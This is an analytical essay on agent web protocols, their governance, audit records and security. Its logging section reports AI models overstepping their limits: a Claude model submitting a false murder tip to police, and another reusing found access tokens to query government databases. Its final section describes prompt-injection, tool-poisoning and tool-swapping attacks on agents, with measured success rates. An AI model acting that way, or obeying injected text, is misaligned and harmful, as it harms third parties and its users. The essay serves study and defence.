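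In February, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) described a technical committee that reviews proposals for new projects and has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. Nalley works for Amazon Web Services and chairs the governing board. The Gold members' representative at the time came from Shopify.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had grown quickly, to 305 members by 22 October. The payments company Visa joined as a Gold member in the summer, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, became an Associate, according to an August announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Visa can therefore stand for a board seat, but the civil liberties group can't. A charity can also become eligible if it can afford Gold membership, as the Gates Foundation did in October.

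Paying for one of these seats doesn't give a member control over what MCP contains, despite what the foundation's price list suggests. Individual projects keep authority over their own technical direction, and the technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch. But when Anthropic donated the protocol, lead maintainers from Anthropic could veto changes to it, so much of the practical authority over MCP started out with people from one company.

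The move has already reduced one kind of lock-in. OpenAI and a community project called MCP-UI had separate ways for a tool to show a form or chart inside a chat. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released a shared version, MCP Apps. A hotel can now build one booking form that works in ChatGPT, Claude and other software. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance, which is plausible because OpenAI had an obvious reason to avoid building on a protocol owned by a rival.

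But OpenAI and Anthropic kept their app directories. As with AMP, a neutral foundation now holds the format, while the companies that wrote it still decide which apps or pages their users see.

### WebMCP: shipping a draft

WebMCP is a community group draft, so it isn't on the W3C's standards track. The group agreed only in May 2026 to seek wider review, including from the W3C's privacy and security groups. People from Google and Microsoft wrote the draft, and OpenAI has become one of its main promoters. Nabors says that in September OpenAI ran a contest with Google Chrome, Cloudflare, Shopify and others for developers who added WebMCP to their sites.

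The Web Machine Learning Community Group's list of WebMCP implementations on 5 November included Chrome, Edge and ChatGPT's desktop app, as well as an experimental version in Brave and planned support on Meta's display glasses. Mozilla and Apple were still discussing their positions on WebMCP.

Mozilla and Apple still have some influence, because the W3C normally expects more than one independent implementation before it approves a standard, and Chrome and Edge run on the same engine. Apple's view matters especially, because in most countries it requires browsers on the iPhone to use its own engine. If Apple refused to support WebMCP, a hotel couldn't rely on it for guests who book on an iPhone.

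The design has changed while developers were using it. The group removed two functions in March, and a few weeks later it replaced the way a page withdraws a tool. It then moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser. These changes are a nuisance for early adopters, but they also show that the draft isn't settled yet.

Some unfinished parts of the standard are meant to protect users, such as the step where a site asks a traveller to confirm a booking. OpenAI's own safeguard reviews each call to a site's tool before it runs and can ask the user to confirm, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP*. That is better than waiting for the committee, but it makes a traveller's protection depend on which vendor's agent they use. The first widely used version may also become the model for the rest.

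### Web Bot Auth: production first, adoption later

Cloudflare published its proposal for signed agents in May 2025 and presented the case for them at an IETF meeting that July. The presenter, Mark Nottingham, works for Cloudflare and wrote RFC 9518. The IETF approved a working group in October. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group's task is to standardise how automated clients authenticate themselves to websites intended for people. The group must consider the effect on the web's openness and take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". It is not allowed to assign reputations to bots, so it does not control the lists used to decide which agents are trustworthy.

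At the group's first meeting after approval, in Montréal on 4 November 2025, so many participants questioned the plan that the chairs dropped the detailed proposals and returned to the question of what problem the group was solving. One chair, David Schinazi, said that perhaps they had "jumped the gun", according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

Daniel Gillmor gave the example that seems to have persuaded the most people. A bot from Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, might want to check what price a site shows anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the site can show it a different price. A hotel that charges some guests more could use signatures to avoid being caught. Gillmor also feared that the system would amount to a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper said that commercial companies would manage, and that the group should worry about independent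 bots run with good intentions and little money.

Nottingham acknowledged in the same discussion that bots would build reputations over time, which could favour those already established. John Levine compared this with email, where reputation systems have had three decades to develop and still aren't perfect.

Seventeen days later, Amazon Web Services added support for the signatures to its web firewall, announcing that "AWS WAF now automatically allows verified AI agent traffic" (AWS, 2025). OpenAI was signing its agents' requests, and Vercel and Akamai joined Cloudflare in verifying signatures, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*.

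The working group had planned to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but it hadn't adopted any by then. One of the Montréal critics, Eric Rescorla, had meanwhile co-written the rival proposal for anonymous authentication. The IETF (2026) agenda for the July meeting allotted each proposal 40 minutes. On 1 September the group adopted the signature draft, fourteen months after Cloudflare began accepting signatures. Adoption only makes the draft the group's working text, which members can still change or fail to finish.

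### Who controls the payment protocols

Companies have kept the most direct control over payments. Akamai describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay as efforts to make automated transactions verifiable. OpenAI and Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a shopper check out inside a chat. Google led the Agent Payments Protocol and developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify. Coinbase created x402, which uses the web's "Payment Required" status code to charge agents in stablecoins. Coinbase and Cloudflare set up a foundation for x402.

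Several of these protocols have published specifications that anyone can use, but a hotel that implements one still needs a payment company to process payments. Card networks can also enforce their preferences through the rules on disputed charges. If a network protected merchants from losses only when an agent followed its protocol, few hotels would accept any other, however good it was.

Several protocols give merchants some choice. The arithmetic at the start suggests that even a large platform could support four or five of them at a reasonable cost. A small hotel will probably support whichever its booking software includes.

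### What shipping first does to everyone else's bargaining power

Before anyone depends on a protocol, its designers need other people's agreement and can easily change the design. Once products are running on it, the designers can proceed without agreement, and any change breaks someone's software. Objectors can then no longer credibly threaten to stop the project, as EFF found with encrypted video. They keep some influence, because a standards body can still offer the designers respectability and a better chance that competitors will join.

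Critics of Web Bot Auth could change its text, but the companies that shipped products chose the defaults. The critics delayed the work and got a serious hearing for an alternative. Meunier and Major also added a statement that a missing signature proves nothing about a visitor, which addresses a real fear about anonymous browsing. But a site's firewall settings determine what happens to visitors who don't sign, and Amazon had already decided to let signed agents in automatically.

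Small sites have some bargaining power because an agent-native interface is useless without sites that publish one. OpenAI and Google wouldn't need contests to promote WebMCP if developers were rushing to add it. But small sites make this decision separately, and each of thousands of small hotels, for example, may fear losing bookings to the hotel next door if it waits. Publishers were in the same position with AMP, and most of those that wanted search traffic adopted it. Shopify is large enough to negotiate for its merchants, and its interests overlap with theirs but aren't identical.

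Users have the least influence. Browser makers and agent vendors represent them in all three groups, and the Web Bot Auth charter puts user authentication out of scope. Anyone can join the IETF's discussions for free, but Nottingham acknowledges that the time, money and expertise needed to take part effectively tend to favour large companies. A traveller who wants sites to explain why they turned an agent away would have to follow technical mailing lists for months to get that requirement into a draft.

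### The case for running code

Engineers have good reasons to build before they standardise. The IETF has long described its approach as "rough consensus and running code". XHTML 2 shows the risk of standardising first. A committee spent years on a language that browser makers didn't want to implement, and the browser makers developed the version of HTML that worked.

MCP is a more recent example. In early versions, the agent and server opened a session with a handshake and kept track of it. This is simple with one server, but a popular service spreads its requests across many machines, which then all need to know about the session. A committee might have foreseen this problem, but developers running MCP at scale were bound to run into it. The July 2026 version removed the handshake and lets any machine answer any request.

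In another case, however, the review of Web Bot Auth did raise a weakness in a system that was already in use. At the Montréal meeting, four months after Cloudflare began accepting signatures, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could publish someone else's public key at their own address, which created a risk of impersonation. The current draft has detailed rules for tying each key to the address where a site found it.

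Running code best exposes faults that hurt the people who run it. When sessions fail on a busy server, for example, its engineers find out the same day. But if a site turns away a consumer group's price-checking bot, neither the site nor its network company sees an error, because the software did what they wanted. Outsiders have to raise that kind of fault, and it is easiest to fix before the software is widely used.

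Chrome's trials are a reasonable compromise because they give developers real experience with WebMCP while Google can still change or withdraw it. Sites must register, each trial has an end date, and Chrome's usual policy is to switch a feature off if it appears on more than 0.5% of page loads, so that the web doesn't come to depend on it. This protection is weaker now that ChatGPT's app supports WebMCP outside any trial. Web Bot Auth had no comparable limit, and its draft still lets sites accept an older form of one header because agents in use still send it.

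Nottingham suggests two rules for protocols that add a third party between a user and a site. The third party should be involved only if the user or the site has actively chosen it, and it should be able to see and control no more than its job requires. Cloudflare meets the first rule because the hotel hired it, and the rule doesn't require the traveller's consent as well. Nottingham also points to the body in which browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates agree on common requirements. A similar body, with seats for small developers and consumer groups, could set the criteria for lists of trusted agents, although the largest companies could dominate it too.

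A law that requires access can matter more than who writes the protocol. European rules gave licensed payment firms access to bank accounts without prescribing one API format. Industry groups such as the Berlin Group, whose members are largely banks and payment companies, wrote the formats. Banks strongly influenced the technical details, but they couldn't use a format to refuse a licensed competitor. Most of the websites that agents visit have no such duty to provide access, so the companies that write agent protocols can usually also decide whom to serve with them.

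## Records of what agents did: what becomes auditable, and for whom

The design of an interface also affects what people can find out when something goes wrong. Suppose the traveller's agent books the Lisbon room and the hotel later refuses a refund. The agent may have ignored the traveller's instruction, the hotel's software may have ignored the agent's request, or the terms may have been unclear. To tell which, someone needs the records each party's computers kept at the time.

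### What a click and a tool call leave behind

If the agent clicked through the ordinary page in the traveller's browser, the hotel's web server might keep these lines:

```
203.0.113.24 guest-5821 [05/Dec/2026:14:02:11] GET  /book/rates         200 "Mozilla/5.0 Chrome"
203.0.113.24 guest-5821 [05/Dec/2026:14:02:40] GET  /terms/cancellation 200 "Mozilla/5.0 Chrome"
203.0.113.24 guest-5821 [05/Dec/2026:14:03:27] POST /book/confirm       303 "Mozilla/5.0 Chrome"
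```

Each line gives a network address, an account, a time, a page, a status code and the name of the browser. A person booking by hand would leave the same lines. The agent's own software may keep a fuller trace:

```
step 17  click (612, 488)  screenshot-17.png  "Select the double room"
step 18  click (640, 731)  screenshot-18.png  "Accept the terms"
step 19  click (655, 802)  screenshot-19.png  "Confirm the booking"
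```

To learn from this trace whether the room was refundable, someone has to open the screenshots and read the small print. If the agent used the hotel's remote MCP server instead, the server could store the whole action in one entry:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T14:03:27Z",
  "caller": "agent.example",
  "account": "guest-5821",
  "tool": "book_room",
  "arguments": {
    "rateId": "double-flex",
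    "checkIn": "2027-03-12",
    "checkOut": "2027-03-14",
    "refundableOnly": true,
    "maxTotal": 300
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "confirmed",
    "booking": "LX-20417",
    "total": 284,
    "refundable": false
  }
}
```

This entry would settle the traveller's complaint by showing that the agent asked for a refundable room and the hotel's code booked a non-refundable one. An auditor could also search a million such entries for the same mismatch, which would be slow and expensive with screenshots.

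The hotel gains less than the two samples suggest. Its booking database would store the guest, the rate and the price in either case, so the tool call mainly adds the name of the calling application and the conditions it sent. Screenshots also capture what the page displayed, which the tool record lacks. An agent that only calls tools may never load the cancellation terms that a human guest would have seen.

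The caller's name is reliable here because the agent's application connected with a token the hotel had issued to it. WebMCP has no such token, so the hotel's entry couldn't reliably name the agent. No one has to keep these entries, either. The 2025 version of MCP's specification advised agent applications to log their tool use for auditing, but it left record retention to whoever runs the software.

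| Record | Who holds it | Who else can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and bookings | The hotel | The traveller, through a personal-data request in the EU; a court |
| Filtered traffic and signatures | The network intermediary | The hotel, as its customer; a court |
| Instructions, screenshots and tool calls | The agent vendor, or the traveller if the agent and its model run locally | The traveller, as far as the application shows them; investigators the vendor admits; a court |
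| Payment | The card issuer and the hotel's bank | The traveller and the hotel, for their own transactions |

Neither the hotel nor the vendor has both the traveller's instruction and the hotel's code, so an investigator would need records from each and a way to match them.

### Identifiers that connect the records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to make agents easier to oversee. Agent identifiers would show people and services that they are dealing with an AI system, and could include details such as who deployed it. Real-time monitoring would flag problematic actions as they happen, so that someone could stop them. Activity logs would keep an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The paper describes more and less intrusive versions of each, because an investigator can learn more from a log of every message than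 from a log of payments, but the fuller log also exposes more about the user.

A second paper from that year, *IDs for AI Systems*, attaches the identifier to an instance, such as a single chat session, instead of to a model or a company. If the hotel knows only that a large vendor's agent made the booking, the vendor has millions of sessions to search. A session number in the hotel's entry, if the vendor had stored it too, would let the vendor find the right transcript at once.

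Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which compares what agents need to shared systems the web already relies on, such as HTTPS. For attribution, they propose ways to bind an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them, certify how an agent behaves, and identify particular agents. They also propose channels for reporting incidents and ways to roll back an agent's actions. A hotel booking is fairly easy to roll back, but an email or a police report is harder because someone may already have acted on it.

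Companies have since built parts of this, mostly for their own purposes. Web Bot Auth, the system of signed requests, identifies the service behind a request, and Cloudflare's Hashed User ID identifies one account on one site, but neither identifies a session. The nearest things to certification are Cloudflare's lists and the app directories of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a single company decides who qualifies for each. In 2024, Chan and colleagues discussed concentration of power as a risk of their measures. Every large vendor keeps activity logs, but a site that suspects an agent has no general right to see them and no common procedure for requesting them.

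### What a signed mandate can settle

Payment companies have a stronger reason to create records that other parties will accept, because someone has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a charge. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It is built on mandates, which are signed records of what a person authorised an agent to buy or do.

If the traveller is present, the agent asks the hotel for an offer. The hotel signs a Cart Mandate that states the room and the price, and the traveller checks and approves it with a key on their own device. If the traveller wants the agent to buy later without asking, they sign an Intent Mandate. In Google's first published code, this mandate contains a plain-language description of the purchase and an expiry time, and it can name permitted merchants and require that the purchase be refundable. The agent may generate the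 cart itself once it finds an offer that fits. Any signature the agent adds can show which agent acted, but not that it chose well. The card network and the issuing bank receive a separate Payment Mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

| Traveller's complaint | What the signed records could establish |
|---|---|
| "I never authorised this" | Whether someone with the traveller's key signed a mandate |
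| "The hotel charged me €340" | The price the hotel signed |
| "I asked for a refundable room" | Whether the traveller's mandate required a refund and the hotel's signed offer allowed one |
| "The agent misunderstood what I typed" | Only which version the traveller signed |

The last complaint is the hardest to resolve. The agent turns a conversation into a mandate, which the traveller may approve without reading closely. If the agent left out the refund condition, every signature would be valid and the booking would still be wrong. A record of the conversation would prove the mistake, but the agent vendor normally holds it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the protocols don't show whether a signed cart matched the person's request, and adds that they only help where a merchant has adopted them.

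A mandate also protects the hotel and the bank from a traveller who denies agreeing to a purchase. Once their signature is on file, customers may find it harder to dispute a charge by saying they didn't make it.

### Whether shops publish terms that an agent can check

The same paper reports a benchmark that tests merchants instead of agents. It checks whether an agent can get into a shop's site, whether the published terms are clear enough for the agent to decide on a purchase, and what evidence of those terms would remain afterwards. The paper presents the work as a pilot. All five authors work for Evolutionairy AI, which develops a system for settling agents' purchases and has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

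The researchers set the same task at different shops. At an airline, for example, the agent had to find a round trip for one adult within a set budget, with a full refund if the customer cancelled within 24 hours. They rated seven criteria for each task, including the total price and the cancellation terms. A criterion was "determinate" if the site's own statements settled it, "indeterminate" if the agent could read the page but not settle it, and "unknown" if the agent couldn't see the evidence. A clear statement that there are no refunds made the criterion determinate, since it lets an agent decide.

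Each site was visited in up to three ways. The first used a simple program that fetches pages, and the second used an automated browser. Both identified themselves with a name and a link to the company running them, and both stopped at any barrier. The third used an ordinary browser on a person's own device, operated by an AI assistant while the person approved each step.

The benchmark also gives each visit a readiness score from twenty weighted tests. If C is the share of the weight on tests that the agent could mark as passed or failed, and L is the share on tests that the site passed, the score is 100 × L/C. If the agent could decide every test, the score would lie between 100L and 100(L + 1 − C). A hotel scored 50 with L = 0.075 and C = 0.15, so its score on all twenty tests could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. A subscription service also scored 50, but with L = 0.45 and C = 0.90, so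 its range is only 45 to 55. The researchers rank a merchant only if C is at least 0.9 overall and at least 0.8 in each of five groups of tests, so a merchant can't earn a good rank by hiding most of its pages.

Four large merchants received the full assessment on 29 September 2026. Three refused the declared agents at their offer pages.

| Merchant | Declared agents | Criteria settled in the fullest view | What remained unclear |
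|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Refused | 6 of 7 | The refund, because two policy pages disagreed |
| Resort | Refused | 6 of 7 | The total, because the page gave no basis for tax |
| Subscription service | Automated browser admitted; simple program got an empty page | 3 of 7 | Hardware price, shipping, tax and some refund terms, among others |
| Hotel | Refused | 5 of 7 | The total, and cancellation terms that guests receive only on confirmation |

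The agents couldn't confirm from the published terms that any of the four offers met their mandate. They could at least reject the resort's offer, because its cancellation rule was exact and didn't meet the customer's condition. For the other three offers, an agent with both a budget and a refund condition would have had to guess, ask or give up.

The results don't prove that sites refused the agents for declaring themselves. The ordinary browser opened the pages at all three sites that had refused the declared agents, but those visits differed in other ways too, and the researchers never sent an undeclared program as a control. The declared agents were also unsigned and not registered with any service such as Cloudflare's, so a well-known vendor's signed agent might have got in.

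A wider check suggests that three in four is too high for merchants in general. The researchers tried the home pages of 555 sites belonging to publicly named clients of two payment processors. Neither declared profile could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). Some of those sites were slow, broken or unreachable, and 76 of the 555 actively challenged or refused both profiles. The share of unreadable home pages was 8.4% for lodging, 29.2% for retail and 42.9% for travel, although the travel group had only 35 sites. At 63 of the 555 sites, the server refused even the request for robots.txt.

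The third part of the pilot covered 330 online stores, mostly retailers, and used fixed rules with no AI judging the pages. Of these stores, 115 published enough agent-readable information to qualify for a ranking. The program could work out the full price at only 18 stores. At another 178 it read the page but couldn't work out the full price, in 137 cases because of tax. The rules didn't let the program look up a local tax rate, which a real shopping agent could do, so this result overstates the difficulty. When the researchers had an AI model check 192 verdicts on material terms such as prices and refunds, it agreed with 62% of them, and most of the errors it found were terms that the page stated and the rules had missed.

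The judgments on the four large merchants are even less certain, because a single AI assistant helped write the criteria, collected part of the evidence and decided the ratings, and nobody has independently repeated its work. But anyone can check the kind of fault it found, such as a fee that appears on the hotel's site for one set of dates but not for another.

The benchmark's last question matters most to the hotel guest in a dispute. At all four merchants, the only evidence for the terms an agent could settle before buying was the agent's own record of the page, which the researchers rank as the weakest kind. A merchant's signature would show that it had committed to the terms. An independent witness's capture of the page would show that the merchant had displayed them, and the payment processor's record would show the amount and the time. The assessment stopped before checkout, so it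 doesn't count the confirmation email a guest would normally receive after paying.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In one case from 2026, two organisations had records of an agent's mistake, and neither noticed for more than two months. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic reported the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with several others in which Claude had exploited software flaws, reached restricted data or submitted sensitive forms.

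Anthropic had sent the model to randomly chosen web pages and told it to invent example tasks and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty.

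The police had the tip in their website's records, marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they didn't know about it until Anthropic called. Anthropic had the test log but didn't find the tip there until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified the police on 7 October by most accounts, or on 8 October by its own. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

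A signed request or an honest User-Agent string would have shown the police that an Anthropic agent had filled in the form. That wouldn't have helped much by itself, because nobody was reading the spam. The site's software would also have needed to automatically reject tips from declared agents or hold them for review, and most people would probably agree that a form for witnesses should do that.

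Better records at Anthropic could have saved more of the 72 days. If the police form had been a tool called `submit_tip`, with a hint that the action was consequential, Anthropic's software could have flagged the submission the same day. A click on a button marked "Submit" is harder to distinguish from thousands of harmless clicks, though a filter for forms sent to police and government sites would have caught it too. The last nine or ten days are a different problem, because Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. A rule requiring a company to warn the affected site before finishing its review would have shortened that part.

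Anthropic already had far more records than it could easily read, and a search of such records finds only the kind of action that someone thought to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, including a fourth intrusion. Anthropic came across these while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, having found no other intrusion as serious. Nineteen days later it found the police tip, which involved no intrusion.

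Anthropic has since added real-time checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that try to break out of a test or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the tip, because Anthropic had given this model web access on purpose. Anthropic wrote in its October report that newer tools had blocked every case in the report when it tested them. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

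In other cases from that report, the website's own log would have been little help. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In another task, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the database without paying the agency's fee. The requests in both cases carried valid credentials. An administrator might have noticed an unusual number of queries, but would have had no reason to suspect an AI model unless the requests identified one.

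### What a log doesn't explain

A complete list of an agent's calls doesn't show why it made them. From the police records alone, the tip looks like a lie from an anonymous person. Anthropic read the transcript and concluded that Claude was producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, although the company says its view may change. The remedy depends on the motive, because a model that sets out to deceive the police is a much more serious problem than a badly written instruction, which is easy to fix.

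The same gap appears in the intrusions Anthropic analysed. In one, SecurityWeek reports, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of an authorised exercise, and only 1% considered that they might belong to an outsider. The victim's server log would show only an attack. A transcript also allows experiments. Anthropic edited the transcript of a different incident to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. The result is stronger evidence than the model's own explanation, and nobody could have obtained it from a record of requests.

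Written reasoning is incomplete evidence too, because a model may not write out everything that influenced its choice. A monitor that sees only a log of tool calls has even less evidence. It will catch a booking that breaks a stated limit, but it could miss an agent that spreads a harmful task over many ordinary-looking calls.

### What logging costs users

The records that help an investigator most also reveal the most about the user. The hotel's single log entry includes the highest price the traveller was willing to pay. An agent's screenshots can include anything on the screen, such as home addresses and other people's messages. A vendor that stores screenshots from every task has a record of one person's shopping, travel, banking and health appointments that no single website could assemble.

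Once a log exists, others can demand it. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. The users weren't parties to the lawsuit and could do little about the order. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

Identifiers create a similar risk. If an agent used the same session number at the hotel, an airline and a pharmacy, those businesses could combine their records. Using a new number for each site would prevent most of this and still let the vendor find the right transcript. Vendors could also keep full details only for consequential actions, such as payments and submitted forms, and delete the rest after a few days. Under that rule, Anthropic would have kept the police tip, but perhaps not the earlier steps that explain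 why the model wrote it.

A vendor can also prove that a log is unaltered without handing it over in advance. The vendor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the log, and gives it to the hotel or an independent service at the time of booking. In a dispute, the vendor produces the log and anyone can check it against the hash. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a hash preserves what someone captured but doesn't prove that it was true, and that proving when they captured it takes a further mechanism that both sides trust.

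### Whose record it is

Each party designs its records for its own needs. The hotel keeps what it needs to charge guests and contest disputes and has no commercial reason to record the refundable rates its search tool left out. A vendor keeps what helps it fix and defend its product. Neither has to tell the traveller that a useful record exists, and either may delete it before the traveller asks.

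Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing findings that outsiders would have had trouble discovering. But it chose which cases to describe and how to classify them, and it judged their real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and to protect their systems. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure and said that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts is a step towards that, but it depends on an agreement with Anthropic, whose models METR is examining.

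Private logs can also leave a court with two incompatible accounts, as in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over how Comet works. Those companies can afford to fight over the evidence for months, but a traveller with a €284 complaint can't. A signed copy of the booking record, delivered automatically when the agent makes the purchase, would serve the traveller better if it had the agent's request and the hotel's answer in the same file.

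## New ways to attack agents, and who is able to stop them

A traveller's agent reads text written by hotels, advertisers and guests who leave reviews, as well as by the traveller. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from information. A person will ignore a strange command in a hotel review, but an agent may obey it, using the traveller's login and saved card.

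### Hostile text on ordinary pages

In June 2026 the security firm LayerX described an attack it called BioShocking, in which a web page gets an agent to reveal private data by presenting this as part of the rules of a game. All six tools LayerX tested leaked data, and most of their makers hadn't yet fixed the problem (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). The affected browsers included Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). OpenAI has since merged Atlas into ChatGPT.

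LayerX tested this method in an experiment, but it also appears on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The text shows that somebody expects the method to work, but not how many agents have paid.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of how often such attacks succeed. The table combines its first results for a browser agent, which Willison (2025) discussed, with later results from Anthropic and from a system card that VentureBeat analysed. "Safeguards" here means protections around the model, such as filters for hostile text.

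| Test | Agent or model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, attacker that adapts over 100 attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026, 129 test environments | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The rows aren't comparable, because Anthropic changed the tests. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Opus 4.5 without safeguards, but it did better than the older Sonnet 4.6, which scored 50.7% on the same May 2026 test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

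That is a large improvement in a year. Still, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers try. A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who can reach many agents. If 100,000 agents read a hostile page and the attack works on 0.5% of them, it works 500 times.

Persistence also helps attackers. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported in February 2026, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. This suggests that narrower interfaces may be safer, although the test did not include tools provided by websites.

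Customers can't easily compare vendors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services, and it gave a robustness score instead of an attack rate.

### What tools remove, and whom they require people to trust

If the hotel publishes a `book_room` tool, the agent no longer has to guess which button confirms a booking, and it can't click an advert that moved under the cursor. It can also skip most of the page, including any text that someone hid there. But an agent that also looks at the page can still come across that text.

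The tools create new trust relationships in exchange. The table lists the main ones.

| Problem | Whom the traveller has to trust | What fails | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tool description | The site or server that wrote it | The agent chooses a tool that does something else | The publisher; the agent vendor can filter descriptions |
| Tool changed after approval | The publisher, to keep it the same | An old approval covers new behaviour | The agent's software or a directory, by checking changes |
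| Hostile content in results | The site, to handle other people's text safely | The agent follows a guest's review instead of the traveller | The site and the agent vendor |
| Over-broad permissions | The server's operator, to use only what the task needs | One mistake exposes the whole account | The site that grants access; the traveller, by revoking it |
| Compromised server or directory | Its operator | Genuine names lead to hostile code | The operator; a directory can delist a server |
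| Stolen signing key | The agent vendor | An impostor passes as a trusted agent | The vendor, then each site that stored the key |
| Different content for agents | The site | The traveller and the agent see different terms | The site; the vendor can compare the two versions |

### Tools that mislead the agent

An agent decides what to do based on tool descriptions and the results that tools return, so *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) treats both as places where an attacker can influence the agent. A malicious hotel could hide instructions in the description of its search tool. Even an honest hotel could unknowingly pass on hostile text, because its tool returns reviews that anyone can write. A hint that marks those reviews as untrusted helps only if the agent's software acts on it.

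An attacker can also replace a tool without giving the agent any hostile instructions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks that claim a tool's name or swap the tool during the agent's task. The agent calls `book_room` as planned, but the attacker's code receives the call. Hotel pages commonly run scripts from advertising, analytics and chat companies, so the traveller may have to trust those companies too.

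By default, WebMCP hides a page's tools from other websites, and Chrome for Developers advises owners to share them only with named sites they trust. That doesn't protect against a script the hotel has placed in its own page. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) proposes that the browser keep a record of each tool's owner that scripts couldn't forge, and let only holders of a valid certificate register or withdraw a tool. This would fix the weakness, but someone would have to issue the certificates.

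### Tools that change after approval

The traveller approves a connection to a remote MCP server once, but the operator can change the software later. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the Postmark service, had started copying every message to an address its author controlled. The first 15 versions had been harmless. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using it. The author deleted it from the public package registry, which prevented new installations, but existing copies kept running.

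*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often MCP servers change, using all 21,643 servers in the public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had undergone a "silent change", meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes edits to descriptions, which 36.4% of the servers had.

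The more worrying group is the 370 servers that kept their names but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. But neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and users who have already installed the server get no notice of the move. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show whether `book_room` still does what it did last month.

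Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so even a careful user who reviewed a server on its first day might have seen a version that was replaced later that day.

### How common the flaws are

Three studies looked for weaknesses in MCP servers and got very different results for tool poisoning (hostile content in tool definitions). *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises the earliest, Hasan et al. (2025). *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers in July 2026.

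| Study | What it examined | Servers | Tool poisoning | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Open-source code | 1,899 | 5.5% | 7.2% had general security flaws |
| Kraishan | Code of servers in the public registry | 14,353 | None found | About 7.6% had a high-severity weakness |
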